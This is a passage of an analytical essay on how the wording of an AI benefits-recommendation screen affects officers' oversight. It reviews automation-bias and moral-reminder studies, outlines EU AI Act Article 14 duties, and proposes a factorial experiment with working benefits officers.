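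Deciding first brought no overall benefit. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, physicians who had decided first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who had seen the AI's answer first. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that this gap could be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that deciding first protects people. The initial answers of physicians who decided first stayed about as accurate throughout, so some of them had the right answer and gave it up, possibly because they had read that the AI was 96 per cent accurate and doubted themselves rather than the AI.

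The people who played drone operators in experiments by Holbrook and colleagues also answered first, but they usually gave in when the robot disagreed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. People seem able to think about a case for themselves and still defer to a machine.

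Making the evidence easy to check may be more useful. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, totaling 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Opening page 3 takes a few seconds, but searching a 60-page file for a reason to disagree could take half an hour.

Hiding the recommendation would also achieve little in an office where officers see only flagged cases, because they would know that the program had recommended stopping the payment in each one. To prevent this, the office would have to mix in cases that the program had not flagged, which would take more time.

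### Moral reminders and AI colleagues

A simpler idea is to remind officers to be good, but an experiment that supported such reminders did not replicate. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that students cheated less on number puzzles if they had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments than if they had recalled ten books. The students marked their own work, and the Commandments group claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles. In 2018, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a replication by 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants. In its main analysis, the Commandments group claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

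The replication is a good reason not to put "Remember to act with integrity" at the top of the screen. It is less relevant to a sentence describing what a particular claimant will lose, because recalling the Commandments gave the students no information about who would be worse off if they cheated.

An AI colleague that argues with the officer could raise more specific points. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025), 217 students discussed how to program a self-driving car that must choose between its passenger and pedestrians. Some students talked in groups of three people. In other groups, the third member was secretly a GPT-5 chatbot that either supported the other two or questioned their ideas.

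Care-related words made up 8.25 per cent of what students wrote alongside the contrarian chatbot and 7.84 per cent in the all-human groups, a difference of about one word in every 240, or one word every 17 or 18 messages. Jin and colleagues describe this as stronger appeals to care, but the statistically significant result is for the balance between words about care and words about authority. Most of the change in that balance came from authority words, which fell from about 1.65 to 1.28 per cent.

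The contrarian chatbot did not reliably change decisions either. An estimated 30 per cent of students changed their minds when working with it, compared with 17 per cent in the all-human groups, but both estimates are very imprecise. The supportive chatbot did more for the quality of argument. Students who worked with it gave reasons or qualifications for 86 per cent of their claims, compared with 76 per cent in the all-human groups. Only about a quarter of the students recognized that their colleague was an AI. A benefits officer would know that the chatbot was an AI and might dismiss its objections as a feature of the software.

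*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) examines a narrower role, moral compliance, in which an AI checks that people follow rules others have already set, such as a clothing company's ban on forced labour among its suppliers. The AI doesn't decide what is right. In five studies, consumers rated AI more favourably than people in this role because they thought it lacked ulterior motives. In the benefits office, such a program could prevent staff from closing a case until someone had opened the medical letter.

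But consumers' approval doesn't show that an AI would do the job well, and these consumers were neither claimants nor benefits officers. A program gains nothing from a cut, but the manager who configures it may have a savings target. Officers might also check less carefully if they thought a program was responsible for the ethics of the case. That would be a new form of Cummings's moral buffer, and an experiment on compliance tools should test for it.

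### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law already recognizes automation bias. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output;
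- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene or stop the system.

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that assesses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. The tool in case 4471 would almost certainly count too.

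Article 14 requires suppliers to help operators stay aware of automation bias, but not to show that their screens reduce it. A page in a training manual might be enough, though awareness can be hard to maintain in practice. In the heart-sound experiment, only 6 of the 48 physicians reported noticing that the AI was getting worse. Article 14's duty to help operators interpret the output is more useful for rewording the screen, because the original doesn't explain "Confidence 0.82". The article doesn't mention how screens should name actions or people, so it doesn't expressly rule out "optimise support package".

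These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, and the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the same date. A tool already in use by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits office could therefore lawfully keep an old screen for more than three years.

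Some of the wording from earlier cases may also fall outside the rules. The European Commission treats a program that summarizes medical reports for a case handler as exempt from the high-risk requirements if the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But a busy handler uses a summary largely to avoid reading the reports. If the summary says "did not attend" and omits the stay in hospital, the protection works only if the handler reads the reports anyway.

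### Objections to plainer wording

Officers may stop noticing the warnings. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* describes alert fatigue as a weaker response to alerts that are frequent but seldom useful. An officer who reads "18 of every 100 such recommendations are wrong" on 500 screens a month will probably ignore it by the second week. According to guidance from Health Education England, overcautious algorithms can make alert fatigue more likely where staff make many decisions, such as in emergency departments. Officers are more likely to keep noticing the line about the hospital letter, because it appears only when there is a letter. The general error rate might work better in training and in a monthly report than on every screen.

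Plain wording could also distress the officers. Those who read every day about the income that people are about to lose may become exhausted or numb, or resign. If the most troubled officers leave, those who remain may be the ones who care least. Some distress is appropriate when an office wrongly cuts off 90 people a month, and the best way to relieve it is to make fewer mistakes. But it would be cruel to describe the harm vividly to officers who have no real power to prevent it, so the new wording should come with time to investigate and permission to refuse.

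The new screen would also take longer to read. If it adds 40 seconds to each of 500 decisions a month, that is about five and a half hours of extra work. If it prevents even 9 of the 90 wrongful cuts, that is 37 minutes for each person who keeps their income, which seems worthwhile. The same delay may not be acceptable when ranking emergency calls, where someone could die in those 40 seconds. For urgent work, it makes more sense to agree on short, plain terms in advance and keep forced pauses for decisions that can wait.

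The most serious objection is that vivid wording manipulates people. A designer who adds "She has two small children" knows what effect it is likely to have. If the law doesn't allow officers to consider children, the sentence encourages them to break the rules, and a single man who missed the same appointment would lose his payment while she kept hers. Showing the same kinds of information about everyone would reduce this problem but not remove it, because some people's circumstances arouse more sympathy than others'.

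A reasonable rule would be to show only facts that the officer may lawfully consider, describe both possible mistakes, and use the same template whether or not the facts favour the claimant. The designer's willingness to tell officers why each sentence is there is also a good sign. In most systems, the amount that someone will lose passes these tests because the loss is a direct result of the decision, but a photograph of a crying child does not.

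Others will say that no vocabulary is neutral. A manager could object that "stop payment" makes a lawful penalty sound arbitrary, and prefer "apply sanction". The companies whose models write such text ask for neutrality but don't settle disputes like this. In the Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, OpenAI asks its models to take an objective point of view by default. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones on contested questions. Anthropic also asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", which is good advice for people who write button labels too.

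The objection that every description is selective is correct, but a claimant can still disprove a factual statement with a date more easily than a word like "optimise". When people can't agree on which term is most neutral, the office could choose the one the claimant could most easily correct.

### An experiment with working benefits officers

The central question is whether wording changes what operators do when they have access to the facts. A factorial experiment could answer it and show which parts of the screen matter. Each part would appear in either its original or plain wording, and every combination would be tested.

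| Element | Original | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Person | "Non-compliant" | "The claimant missed one appointment, on 3 March" |
| Act | "Optimise support package" | "Stop payment" |
| Consequence | Not mentioned | "She will lose £640 a month" |
| Decider | "Recommended action" | "The program recommends this. You make the decision" |
| Error rate | "Confidence 0.82" | "About 18 of every 100 such recommendations are wrong" |

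Five elements with two wordings each give 2⁵ = 32 versions of the screen. The participants would be working benefits officers. Each would see only one version, because an officer who saw both "optimise support package" and "stop payment" would realise that they meant the same thing. All would learn beforehand what each action does and what the score means, and could open the complete file.

Each officer would decide 32 closed cases in which independent reviewers had already established the right answer. Using closed cases would avoid putting real claimants at risk. The program would recommend stopping the payment in all of them, rightly in 16 and wrongly in the other 16. Let *R* be the share of right recommendations that officers approve and *W* the share of wrong ones. Their ability to tell the two apart is

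*D* = *R* − *W*.

Suppose officers with the original wording approve 90 per cent of the right recommendations and 50 per cent of the wrong ones, so *D* is 40 points. If plain wording changes these figures to 88 and 40, *D* rises to 48, and officers have become better at protecting people who don't deserve the cut. If it changes them to 80 and 40, *D* is still 40, and officers have only become more reluctant to stop any payment. An experiment that included only wrong recommendations couldn't distinguish these two cases, because approvals would fall to 40 per cent in both.

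About 490 officers would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in *W* from 50 to 45 per cent, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same officer. The study can test all five elements on the same officers, because half of them see each wording of each element. Testing whether one element changes the effect of another by 5 points would take about four times as many officers.

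The researchers should measure all three parts of conscience, and as far as possible without relying on what officers say about themselves:

- for noticing harm, whether officers open the hospital letter before deciding, and what they remember about the claimant's loss once the screen is gone;
- for feeling responsible, a rating of their own responsibility, and whether their letter to the claimant says "I have decided" or "it has been decided";
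- for readiness to question or refuse, how often they ask for an explanation, refer the case to a supervisor or reject the recommendation.

They should also record how long each decision takes and how distressed the officers are at the end of the day. A randomly chosen half of the officers would learn that a computer had picked their wording at random, so that they could not take the wording as a sign of what the office wanted. With 490 officers, the experiment could detect a difference between the two halves in the effect of wording only if that difference was about 10 points or more.

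The officers would then use the same version on more closed cases for three months, perhaps for an hour a week. If the effect disappeared by the third month, that would suggest that people stop noticing plain words, as they do warnings. If it grew, that would suggest that officers need time to learn how to read a new screen.

With this many officers, a result close to zero would make it unlikely that any single element changes *W* by more than about 4 points on average, at least among trained staff who can see the whole file. The office would then do better to spend its money on finding the 90 wrong flags than on renaming the button.
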